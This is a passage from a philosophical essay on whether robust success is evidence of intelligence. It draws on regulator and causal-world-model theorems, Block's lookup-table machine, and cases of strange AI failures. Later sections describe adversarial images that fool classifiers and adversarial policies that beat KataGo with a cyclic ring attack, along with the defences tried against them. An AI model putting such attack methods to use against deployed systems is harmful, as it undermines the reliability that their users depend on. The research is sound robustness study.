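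No definition of intelligence is generally accepted. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six candidates: IQ tests, complex problem solving, reward optimisation, adaptation to an environment, efficient learning, and prediction. Chen judges them by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's four criteria for turning an everyday concept into a scientific one: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Chen considers a definition imprecise if it relies on words such as "broad" or "complex". The same objection could be made to Legg and Hutter's "wide range". Their formula makes the phrase exact only after someone chooses a reference machine.

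Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. Anyone who measures accuracy still has to decide which situations to test and how to combine the results. A system that predicts perfectly on ordinary days but fails in every emergency will score very well on average and very badly in the worst case, just as the brittle agent does.

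## What robust success implies about a system's inner workings

The evidential thesis can do without a formula for intelligence. What it needs is a reason to think that unintelligent systems could hardly achieve robust success, and the most developed reason concerns inner models:

1. A system that succeeds across a rich enough perturbation class must carry a model of how its surroundings work.
2. Having and using such a model is central to intelligence.
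3. Robust success is therefore at least strong evidence of intelligence.

The earliest attempt to prove the first premise came from cybernetics, and AI researchers have since proved stronger results. The second premise is philosophical, and no theorem could settle it.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby conclude that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, which is also the title of their paper. In their setting, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome, just as a skid and the driver's steering determine whether a car spins. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are.

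Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways, which lead to different outcomes, and that these outcomes make up 60% and 40% of the total. If the regulator uses the first response more often, until the split is 70 to 30, the entropy of the outcomes drops from 0.97 to 0.88 bits, so the regulator was not optimal. All its responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome. The simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby count this as a model, because a fixed mapping takes the system's states to the regulator's actions. They concluded that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment.

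Conant and Ashby proved much less than the claim that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator which only copied the system's state would count as a model. In the proof, the regulator also sees the complete state, so it never has to infer anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, note that even a regulator that responds to every state in the same way would qualify. The theorem also judges regulators by how low they keep the entropy of outcomes, which doesn't guarantee success. A driver who always steers the wrong way, and so always spins, is optimal by this standard. Conant and Ashby grant that other regulators may do equally well without being models, but call them unnecessarily complex.

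Wentworth then gives four conditions under which a regulator does need an inner model. It must choose as well as possible, and it must receive some information early and keep it until later. It must be under pressure to store as little as possible, and it must face many possible tasks, depending on what it learns later. Suppose the cup robot looks round the kitchen in the morning and learns only in the afternoon what to fetch. If any two different beliefs about the kitchen would call for different actions on at least one errand, the least the robot can store without doing worse on some errand is the probability of each state of the kitchen, given what it saw.

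### A wet floor and a yellow sign

Disturbances can make similar demands on a system with only one task. Suppose the robot crosses a hall every day, and a cleaner mops the hall on half of the days. The floor is wet on nine in ten of the days when the cleaner mops and on one in ten of the other days. The cleaner checks the floor every day and puts up a yellow sign whenever it is wet. The robot sees the sign and also knows whether the cleaner has mopped. A fast crossing scores 1 on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one, where the robot falls. A slow crossing scores 0.6 on either.

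On ordinary days, a robot does better by slowing down for the sign than by slowing down after mopping. The first policy averages 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, and the second averages 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. A learner that looks only for the strongest correlation will therefore follow the sign.

Then somebody takes the sign away. Mopping still wets the floor, but the robot that relies on the sign now hurries every day and falls on half of those days. It averages 0.5, which is worse than it would have done by always walking slowly.

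| | Ordinary days | Sign removed | Sign always up | New floor covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow if the sign is up | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Slow after mopping | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Best possible | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

In the last column, a new covering leaves the floor wet on one day in ten, whether or not the cleaner mops. The sign is then an excellent predictor of a wet floor, while knowing whether the cleaner mopped is no help. To match the bottom row throughout, the robot has to change its rule to suit the disturbance. It can work out which rule to use if it knows that mopping wets the floor and that a wet floor causes the sign to be put out. It cannot learn this from ordinary days, however many it observes, because the sign and the wet floor always occur together, and its records would look the same if the sign made the floor wet.

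### Robust agents and causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a general result of this kind. In their setting, an agent chooses based on what it observes, and its score depends on its choice and the state of the world. A *causal model* of that world is a graph showing which variables directly influence which others, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes.

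After somebody removes the sign, the robot that follows it has a regret of 0.25, because it averages 0.5 and the best policy 0.75. Richens and Everitt require a limit δ on regret that holds in every disturbed environment σ, which makes this a worst-case standard:

expected score of the agent in σ ≥ expected score of the best policy in σ − δ.

The disturbances are *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that ignores all the others. Examples are fixing the variable at one value, adding a constant to it, or swapping the values of a yes/no variable. The class also includes hiding observations from the agent and choosing among interventions at random. It excludes changes to the goal or to the agent's own decision. The agent is told which disturbance has occurred but gets no practice in the new conditions. An agent that wasn't told would need at least the same knowledge.

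Under these conditions, Richens and Everitt prove three things:

- If the agent chooses optimally under every such disturbance, its policies determine the exact causal model of all the variables that bear on its score.
- If its regret never exceeds δ, they determine an approximate model. For small δ the errors grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.
- Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out a policy with low regret.

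The first two results hold for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much the score varies but never its average.

The theorem also requires that the agent's choice not influence the variables that determine its score. It therefore covers the robot's walking speed but not how it moves cups, though Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend it. The best policy must also depend on the state of the environment. If walking slowly were best on every floor, the robot could be perfectly robust without having learned anything about its environment.

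### How the proof recovers the model

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. In the hall, an observer who knows the scores and the list of variables, but not how they are connected, could proceed as follows:

1. The observer hides the sign and the mopping from the robot and announces a lottery. With probability q, somebody puts up the sign. Otherwise, somebody dries the floor.
2. Let w be the chance that the floor is wet when somebody has put up the sign. A fast crossing is worth 1 − qw on average and a slow one 0.6, so the robot should change from fast to slow when q passes 0.4/w.
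3. The observer raises q and sees the robot slow down at 0.8, which means that w is 0.5.
4. The observer repeats the lottery with somebody taking the sign down. The robot again slows down at 0.8, so the sign has no effect on the floor.
5. The observer repeats it with somebody making the cleaner mop. Now the robot slows down at 0.44, so w is 0.9. With mopping forbidden, the robot hurries at every q, so w must be below 0.4. Mopping therefore does affect the floor.

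The observer learns all this from the robot's speed. The full proof applies the same kind of inference to every relevant variable until it has determined the graph and all its probabilities.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. She cannot experiment on them. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

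### New goals instead of new surroundings

In the 2025 follow-up, Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. Their agent acts over many steps in a finite world that it can observe completely and in which it can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. If its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its policy determines the probability P of each transition between states with an error of at most

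√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method again relies on either-or choices. Suppose a worn switch sometimes lights a lamp. An observer tells the robot to press the switch 100 times and to choose one of two goals, lighting the lamp at most k times or more than k times. If the robot's choice changes when k is near 70, the observer can infer that the switch works about 70% of the time.

An agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 gives an error of at most 0.075 for an event with a probability of one half. An agent only a tenth as successful as the best gives about the same limit if its goals have 1,001 steps. But if P is one in a thousand, the first agent's error can be almost five times P, so the agent may have no information about the event. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare events, including many of the emergencies in which robustness matters most.

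Agents that pursue only immediate, one-step goals need no model, because their policies can be optimal without containing any information about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still had low average error, and the error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world and shows that it also holds for less general agents.

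These results concern versatility more than robustness, because a new goal is not a perturbation. But Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems together that adapting to changed surroundings takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. In an undisturbed hall, a robot can run any errand if it knows that the sign and the wet floor occur together. It needs to know which causes which only when somebody interferes. Chollet ranks robustness below the ability to handle new tasks, but he means robustness to a narrow class of anticipated disturbances, whereas the disturbances here include every local intervention.

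### Robust systems with little or no model

No known animal or machine has low regret under every local intervention. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer disturbances still requires part of the causal model, but that part can be small. If a tester interferes only with the sign, the robot that bases its choice on the mopping scores 0.75 every time, the best possible score, and it doesn't need to know what the sign depends on.

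Good sensors can also take the place of a model. If the robot had a reliable moisture sensor in its feet, it could walk slowly on wet floors and fast on dry ones. That policy would be best whatever happened to the mop or the sign, so the theorem's conditions exclude this case. The thermostat is robust for much the same reason, since it measures the temperature it controls. The roboticist Rodney Brooks generalised the point in 1991, proposing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from constant interaction with it.

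A system that adapts by trial and error can also get the information it needs from its surroundings after they change. Ashby's homeostat had no model of the glass fibre that joined its magnets, and tried settings until it found ones that worked. For such learners, Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that the old and new data together determine the causal model, but not that the learner had this model before the change.

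Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, discuss simulated creatures that perform tasks apparently without a model. They prove that if a system keeps itself or its surroundings within a chosen set of good states, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. These beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, and another observer might attribute different ones. They may also be trivial. A bollard could be interpreted as having the unchanging belief that anything might be happening. The theorem preserves the claim that every good regulator has a model, but having a model in this sense is not evidence of intelligence.

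### Carrying a model and using it

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, from learned simulators to video generators. The argument from inner models is valid only if "model" means the same thing in both premises. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but does not prove that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. Similarly, an astronomer could work out the length of the lunar month from a long enough tide table, although the table performs no astronomical calculations.

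There is a good case for connecting intelligence with the models a system uses. Anyone with an accurate causal model of the hall could work out how to cross it quickly, keep it clean or make a rival fall, without further experience of it. A robot with a list of walking speeds has only those speeds to use, unless something infers the causal model from them.

Researchers have to look inside a system to find out whether it uses a model. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment by Li and colleagues (2022) on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues found a representation of the board in its internal activations. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in its training. This is evidence that the language model used the representation to predict moves, and its successful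 predictions alone could not have provided that evidence.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can reply sensibly to anything a person types in an hour. Its programmers list every possible conversation of that length in which one party's replies make sense. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the questioner's next sentence, it keeps only the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints the fourth. Block holds that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers.

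He extends the example to a robot. If its senses can register only a finite number of patterns in a given time, programmers could in principle list a suitable action for every sequence of patterns. The robot would then behave as intelligently as a person in every situation.

A table of the best walking speed for every disturbance of the hall would meet all the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem. An observer could recover the causal model from the table, even though a system using it would only look up speeds. A system can therefore contain a model in the theorem's sense without using one in the way that matters for intelligence.

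*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. But Block also gives an everyday example in which the inner workings matter. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His seemingly brilliant play stops being evidence of his intelligence once we know how he does it.

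### Size and surprise

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block starts from George Miller's estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes, arbitrarily as he admits, that 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful, and allows perhaps 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible. This is a good reply to someone who defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible behaviour, but it has much less force against the evidential thesis, which concerns the systems we might actually meet.

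The number of possible combinations of disturbances also grows exponentially. If 30 things in a building can each go wrong or not, there are about a billion combinations. With 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no physical system can handle them all by listing them. But if the 300 faults act separately, a model with one entry for each fault can cover every combination.

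Block notes that the table could be smaller if it stored the shared beginnings of conversations only once, used a vocabulary of 850 words, and fell back on stock phrases when it had no reply. Many people lose track of long conversations, so a machine that only had to match them could be smaller still. These reductions help with short, lenient tests, but Block concedes that they only delay the combinatorial explosion. He points out that anyone who disqualifies the table because of how it searches has accepted that inner workings matter to intelligence. This is compatible with the evidential thesis, but not with a constitutive thesis on which only robust behaviour counts.

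Block's ideal machine can handle any disturbance because its list includes everything that anyone could type, but unlisted disturbances are a serious problem for any table small enough to exist. Suppose a table covers half of a perturbation class and fails on the rest. If a tester draws 20 disturbances at random from the class after the table is finished, the table has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all. That chance is much higher if the table's makers can guess which disturbances the tester favours.

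Another of Block's machines poses a bigger problem for the premise that using a model is central to intelligence. It simulates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body, so it uses an extremely detailed model. It need not face a combinatorial explosion, because it solves the same equations over and over. Block thinks that this machine is not intelligent either, but he admits that the claim needs some discussion. His case is weaker here because the machine works out each response afresh instead of repeating one that a programmer thought of.

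Testing many unexpected disturbances can therefore make a lookup table a very unlikely explanation of robust success, but it does not rule out a good sensor or a single response that suits every case. To rule those out in the hall, the tester could disable the moisture sensor and choose disturbances that call for different speeds. A robot that still chose well would very probably contain a compact representation of how things in the hall depend on one another. That would be strong evidence of an ability that is important in most accounts of intelligence, but only for the class of disturbances tested. To find out whether the robot reasons with the representation, somebody would have to alter it, as Li and colleagues did with a model's representation of the Othello board, and watch what the robot did.

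## Whether robustness is necessary or sufficient for intelligence

Robustness is necessary for intelligence if nothing that lacks it is intelligent, and sufficient if everything that has it is intelligent. Anyone who equates intelligence with robustness has to defend both claims. Hardy animals with simple lives cast doubt on sufficiency, while brilliant people and machines that fail in unusual conditions cast doubt on necessity. Robust success can be good evidence of intelligence without being necessary or sufficient for it, just as a high temperature is evidence of an infection even though some infections don't cause one and heatstroke does.

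### Idiots, experts and geniuses

The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has to act before it has learned everything relevant or considered every option. The definition comes close to requiring robustness, because a system that never knows enough will keep meeting conditions it isn't prepared for.

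Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree that coping with such shortages is a key marker of intelligence, but they think the definition is too narrow. They describe three types of system:

- A *Resilient Idiot* thrives on simple strategies because its goals are simple and its environment is stable. Their examples are nematode worms and shellfish that live fixed to one spot.
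- A *Resilient Expert* has so much knowledge, and so many ways of solving each problem, that it doesn't run short of either. Their example is a bee finding its way.
- A *Fragile Genius* does something impressive or complex but copes badly with uncertainty and shortage. Their example is a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but cannot reliably eat, dress or get hold of the materials for composing.

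Pei Wang's definition excludes the Resilient Idiot. Crosby and Shevlin welcome this, but the definition also risks excluding the expert and the genius, so they would give more weight to how complex a system's tasks are and how well it performs them.

### Hardy animals with simple goals

If an adult mussel's goal is to stay alive and reproduce, it achieves this despite tides, storms and winters. Hardly anyone would call it intelligent, so robustness does not seem sufficient for intelligence.

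A defender of sufficiency could argue that the mussel is not robust, since it would die in a meadow. But humans also fail in most places. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) lists interstellar space, the deep sea, the Earth's crust and the middle of the sky. A perturbation class wide enough to exclude the mussel would therefore exclude humans too. The defender could instead accept that the mussel has a little intelligence, as Levin and Resnik do for the thermostat, but robustness would then be sufficient only for a little intelligence.

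A better reply is to narrow the claim so that only robustness across a wide perturbation class, or in pursuit of a hard goal, is sufficient. Width alone doesn't help, because one response can deal with many disturbances. A mussel, for example, closes its shell against crabs, low tide and dirty water. The bee is different because it has several ways to navigate. According to Crosby and Shevlin, it uses landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light (which helps on overcast days) and a record of its own speed and direction. If it loses one of these, it can use another.

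Requiring hard goals raises the suspicion that only difficulty matters. If a mussel and a bee are equally robust at their own goals, and we call the bee more intelligent, robustness can't explain the difference. But some goals are hard because of disturbances, and others are hard even without them. Flying home would be easy if nothing changed, because the bee could reverse its outward movements. It is hard because the wind blows the bee off course, clouds hide the sun and landmarks disappear. Since these disturbances create most of the difficulty, credit for getting home is largely credit for robustness. Writing a symphony is hard even when nothing disturbs the composer, so credit for writing one is mainly credit for baseline performance.

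Even robust success at hard goals may not be sufficient, because under some theories intelligence also depends on where the success came from. Crosby and Shevlin call the Resilient Expert's resilience a hard-won achievement that rests on large investments. In the bee's case, evolution made many of those investments. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills given what it started with, so on his account the bee deserves more credit for the landmarks it learns than for the equipment it inherits. Block's conversation machine, which looks up every reply in a table, is a more extreme case of the same problem.

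Pei Wang's reply about the bee is that his requirement applies to a system's overall situation, not to every task, so an animal can have ample means of navigation and still lack the knowledge and resources for the rest of its life. Crosby and Shevlin answer that we can imagine an expert with plenty of knowledge and resources in every domain, and that it could still be intelligent. But an expert that was never short of knowledge would need an answer ready for everything that could happen to it. It would then resemble Block's machine, a doubtful example of intelligence.

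### The helpless composer

The example of a composer who forgets to eat is meant to show that robustness isn't necessary for intelligence. It works only if the composer is intelligent but not robust. Few people would deny the intelligence, but whether the composer is robust depends on the goal. Forgetting to eat doesn't make someone less robust at composing, because eating and composing are different goals.

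Crosby and Shevlin's composer also fails to obtain the materials for composing, which is more relevant. If the friend who usually brings the paper falls ill, the composer stops writing music, so the composer's work is not robust to losing help. But composing also has disturbances of its own, such as a theme that does not fit its planned movement or an orchestra that loses its only harpist. Someone who could write only when every bar worked out as planned would never finish a symphony. The example therefore shows that a person can be highly intelligent without being robust to domestic trouble, but not that anyone can be intelligent with no robustness at all.

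A defender of necessity could therefore weaken the claim to say that every intelligent system is robust to *some* disturbances. This is probably true but not very informative, since a bollard also meets the condition. A more interesting claim would specify a class of perturbations that every intelligent system can withstand, but then the composer, or someone like him, may be a counterexample.

Crosby and Shevlin think that most people are Fragile Geniuses. Without the knowledge and technology of their culture, most would struggle to find food, build shelter or treat an injury. They deny that modern life requires less intelligence as a result, since specialisation has allowed people to develop quantum mechanics and aeronautical engineering. Pei Wang could reply that his definition is about adaptation. A stranded engineer who can't find food on the first day, but learns which plants are safe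 over the following weeks, does well by that standard. As with the robot that learned to use its weakened arm, how well the engineer does depends on how long the test lasts.

### Many dimensions and no neutral scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a more general argument against necessity. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. This resembles Legg and Hutter's definition, but they deny that a single number can represent it. Their argument has four steps:

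1. A system can be good at one type of goal in one type of environment and bad at a different type of goal elsewhere. Intelligence therefore has an enormous number of dimensions.
2. There is no neutral way to list these dimensions or to decide how much each one counts.
3. Ability on one dimension is often a poor guide to ability on the others.
4. A bizarre failure, taken alone, therefore shows that a system has a blind spot, not that it lacks general intelligence.

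To support the second step, they imagine a model that combines all of a system's abilities into a score of 3.56. Another model that is about as plausible would give a very different score. Leike and Hutter show a mathematical version of this point, in which a change of weights can turn an agent that does nothing into one of the best.

The third step relies on examples of animals with narrow, specialised skills and on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that humans have many separate abilities. This step is weaker for humans than for AI, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. That correlation may not hold for machines. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests but don't have all the abilities that usually go with such a score in a person.

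Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a *strange intelligence*, meaning that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the familiar human one. It combines superhuman ability with errors that few humans would make, sometimes in the same domain. Strangeness is a matter of degree. An octopus's intelligence is stranger to us than a dog's, and AI is stranger than both. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that because AI systems work differently from human brains, we should expect them to fail in different places.

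The argument refutes the claim that a system must withstand some particular disturbance to have general intelligence. It does less damage to the constitutive thesis that robustness is part of what intelligence is. Suppose two robots have identical abilities except that one can also cross wet floors. Any weighting of abilities that gives wet floors some importance ranks that robot higher. A blind spot therefore always reduces a system's intelligence to some degree, and without a neutral weighting there is no neutral basis for calling the reduction small.

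Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare blind spots in AI to optical illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Nobody takes this mistake as evidence that humans lack general intelligence, although it might look ridiculous to a creature that didn't make it.

The comparison holds for perception, but a carpenter who knows about the illusion can measure the lines and cut the wood correctly, even though they still look unequal to her. A system that cannot discover or work around its error has a more serious weakness.

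### Images that fool classifiers

Much of the debate about strange failures concerns adversarial images, which are pictures deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier mislabels them. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains the method. Training a classifier involves calculating how to change each of the network's internal parameters to reduce its error. The same kind of calculation shows how to change each pixel to increase the error. Together, tiny changes to many pixels can make the classifier label a bird as a bicycle with great confidence. The alteration is a perturbation because the picture still shows a bird, so the correct answer is the same.

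In a 2015 paper that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers do not learn the true concepts behind the labels. They compared a classifier to "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data" but turns out to be fake on other data. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called deep learning superficial and said it was "overattribution" to believe that such systems have learned concepts. Their reasoning uses robustness as evidence. If an irrelevant change makes the classifier fail, then perhaps its earlier successes did not come from knowing what birds look like.

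Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer an interpretation from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who trained a classifier entirely on adversarial images. In a simplified version of the experiment, the training set contains images of birds labeled "bicycle", altered so that a classifier identifies them as bicycles, and images of bicycles labeled "bird", altered in the opposite way. Every label looks wrong to a person, yet a classifier trained on such images did well on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that people don't see but that help predict the labels of ordinary photographs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that the classifier responds reasonably, but by an alien process.

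Another experiment in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* fits Goodfellow's description better. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point in a high-dimensional space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After a million examples, it made no errors on 10 million test points. But the boundary it had learned was in the wrong place along most axes, so it had to misclassify some points on the two spheres. A person would need far fewer examples to notice that there were only two distances from the centre.

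People are also susceptible to such alterations. Guy Gaziv and colleagues trained classifiers to resist small changes to an image, then searched for larger changes that would still fool them. These changes measured up to 30 on a scale where two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. The same changes also altered what people reported seeing when an image appeared for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random changes of the same size had no effect. This supports the comparison with optical illusions, at least for classifiers trained this way.

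The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that the errors are orderly, but not that they are harmless. The hidden patterns are useful clues if the goal is to label photographs like those in the training set. But for the goal of saying what a picture shows, they resemble the yellow sign the robot used to detect a wet floor, which worked until somebody interfered with it. Marcus's disagreement with Chilson and Schwitzgebel is therefore partly about which goal to judge the classifier by.

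### A superhuman Go program loses to a weak opponent

Image classifiers have never been far better than people at recognising birds, so their strange errors might just mean they are not good enough yet. Go is a better test because the leading programs are much stronger than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it.

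KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations. In 2022 it was already much stronger than the best human players when it searched 4,096 positions per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, the *adversary*, to beat it. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and progressing to stronger ones, and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's internal settings.

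The researchers' initial adversary exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. They then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing prematurely, and the same adversary lost 1,000 games out of 1,000. But when they trained a new adversary against the repaired version, it found a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This *cyclic* attack also worked without the repair:

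| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In the games KataGo lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

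The adversary beat KataGo without being good at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat the adversary twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to the project's page *Human games*. KataGo, in turn, beats nearly every human. No single number for playing strength can rank all three, because each loses to one of the others. This cycle supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubts about a single scale, even though it occurs within one game with one goal.

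Humans can also copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. *Human games* reports that he beat the strongest bot on a popular Go server in 14 of 15 games. In the other game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points left to win. He also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a top human player would almost never lose to anyone. He had learned a general strategy rather than a particular sequence of moves, since the attack also worked on other programs, including Leela Zero, which he beat in six of nine games.

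### Attempts to remove the blind spot

KataGo's developer began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the new version, and the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. It still used the cyclic attack, in a slightly different form.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was KataGo's continuing practice on cyclic positions. For another, they ran nine rounds in which a defender learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new defender. They also replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. They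 trained new attackers against each defence:

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defended program | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | makes the program give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | long ring with many exposed stones | 512 | 81% |
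| Vision transformer | ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defence won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. But new attacks usually took less computing power to train than the programs they beat. The attack that induced KataGo to give away stones took 6% as much to train as KataGo did.

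*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining both designs reduced the original attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% across 24 games with circular patterns. This is a large improvement against a known attack, but Tseng and colleagues' defended programs also did well until they were tested against a new one.

To a human, the various rings are all versions of the same trick and about equally easy to deal with, but for the programs they seem to be separate problems. In the discussion of *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, KataGo's developer suggests this is because rings can differ in size, in the group they enclose and in many other ways, yet rarely occur when KataGo plays itself. What it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough to the enormous number of possible situations. Each new attacker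 exploits one of the many remaining weaknesses.

The Go results partly support both sides of the dispute. The programs lack a concept that amateurs learn easily, and years of superhuman play did not reveal the gap, as Marcus would expect. But the gap hardly affects how well they play against ordinary opponents, which is what Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect. The results show that even superhuman baseline performance does not guarantee robustness. Only someone who already accepts that KataGo is intelligent, at least at Go, can conclude from them that intelligence does not require robustness.

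KataGo still has a large advantage in ordinary play. In July 2026 the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, won a match against it by two games to one (*Humans strike back*, The Korea Times, 2026), but he received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, in each game. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that he chose the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". In the deciding game he concentrated on securing territory and avoided aggressive fighting, so his win is not evidence that the cyclic weakness remains. Tseng and colleagues tested no network later than that of May 2024, so their results do not show whether KataGo's 2026 networks would lose to a newly trained attacker.

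### Competence and performance

A chess champion can't play while she is asleep, but she keeps her skill at chess. People usually describe this using the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1960s distinction between *competence*, what someone knows or is able to do, and *performance*, what they actually do on a given occasion. Performance can fail for reasons unrelated to competence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of a language model on a server in a desert without power. The model answers no questions, but they think it would be unfair to conclude that it lacks general intelligence. They say the same of a self-driving car at a chess tournament. They add that a dolphin would be equally unfair if it judged humans by their skills in its environment.

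If robustness is to count towards intelligence, some disturbances therefore have to be left out. Three conditions exclude the clearest cases. The disturbance must leave the goal unchanged, as every perturbation does. It must leave the system's way of choosing actions intact and running. And it must leave success possible, so that some policy could still reach the goal with the same body, sensors and energy. The conditions give these results:

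| Disturbance | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person falls asleep | No | she is not choosing any actions |
| Somebody unplugs a server | No | the model is not running |
| A blow to the head destroys a memory | No | it removes the ability instead of testing it |
| A self-driving car has to play chess | No | the goal is different |
| A swimmer sinks to the deep-sea floor | No | no policy would save an unprotected body |
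| A robot's motor weakens | Yes | a different grip would work |
| The lights dim | Only if the camera can still detect the cup | otherwise no policy could find it by sight |
| A Go opponent builds towards a ring | Yes | the program is running and has winning moves available |

A blow to the head may well leave a person less intelligent, but that doesn't show that she was less intelligent before. If it did, people with thicker skulls would be more intelligent. Recovery from partial damage can be evidence of intelligence if the rest of the system can respond to the damage. Ashby's homeostat found new settings when somebody reversed one of its connections, and this recovery counts because its switches still worked. The fair procedure is to treat the undamaged part as the system under test.

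The length of the test also matters. An unplugged server can do nothing, but a mobile robot with a low battery could have gone to its charger an hour earlier. If the test includes that hour, the robot's failure counts against it. The same applies to the composer who runs out of paper, if there was a chance to buy more.

A failure should be excused as one of performance only if the obstacle can be identified independently, as with sleep or a missing power supply, and the system is shown to succeed when somebody removes it. Otherwise, a system's defenders could excuse every failure this way. They could say, for example, that KataGo knows how to deal with rings but fails to notice them in time. The table of results gives this some support, because the adversary won less often when KataGo searched more. But at 10 million positions per move KataGo still lost 72% of its games, and a search of that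 size takes more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. A shortage of time is a poor explanation for missing something that a novice sees at once.

### What depends on the definition

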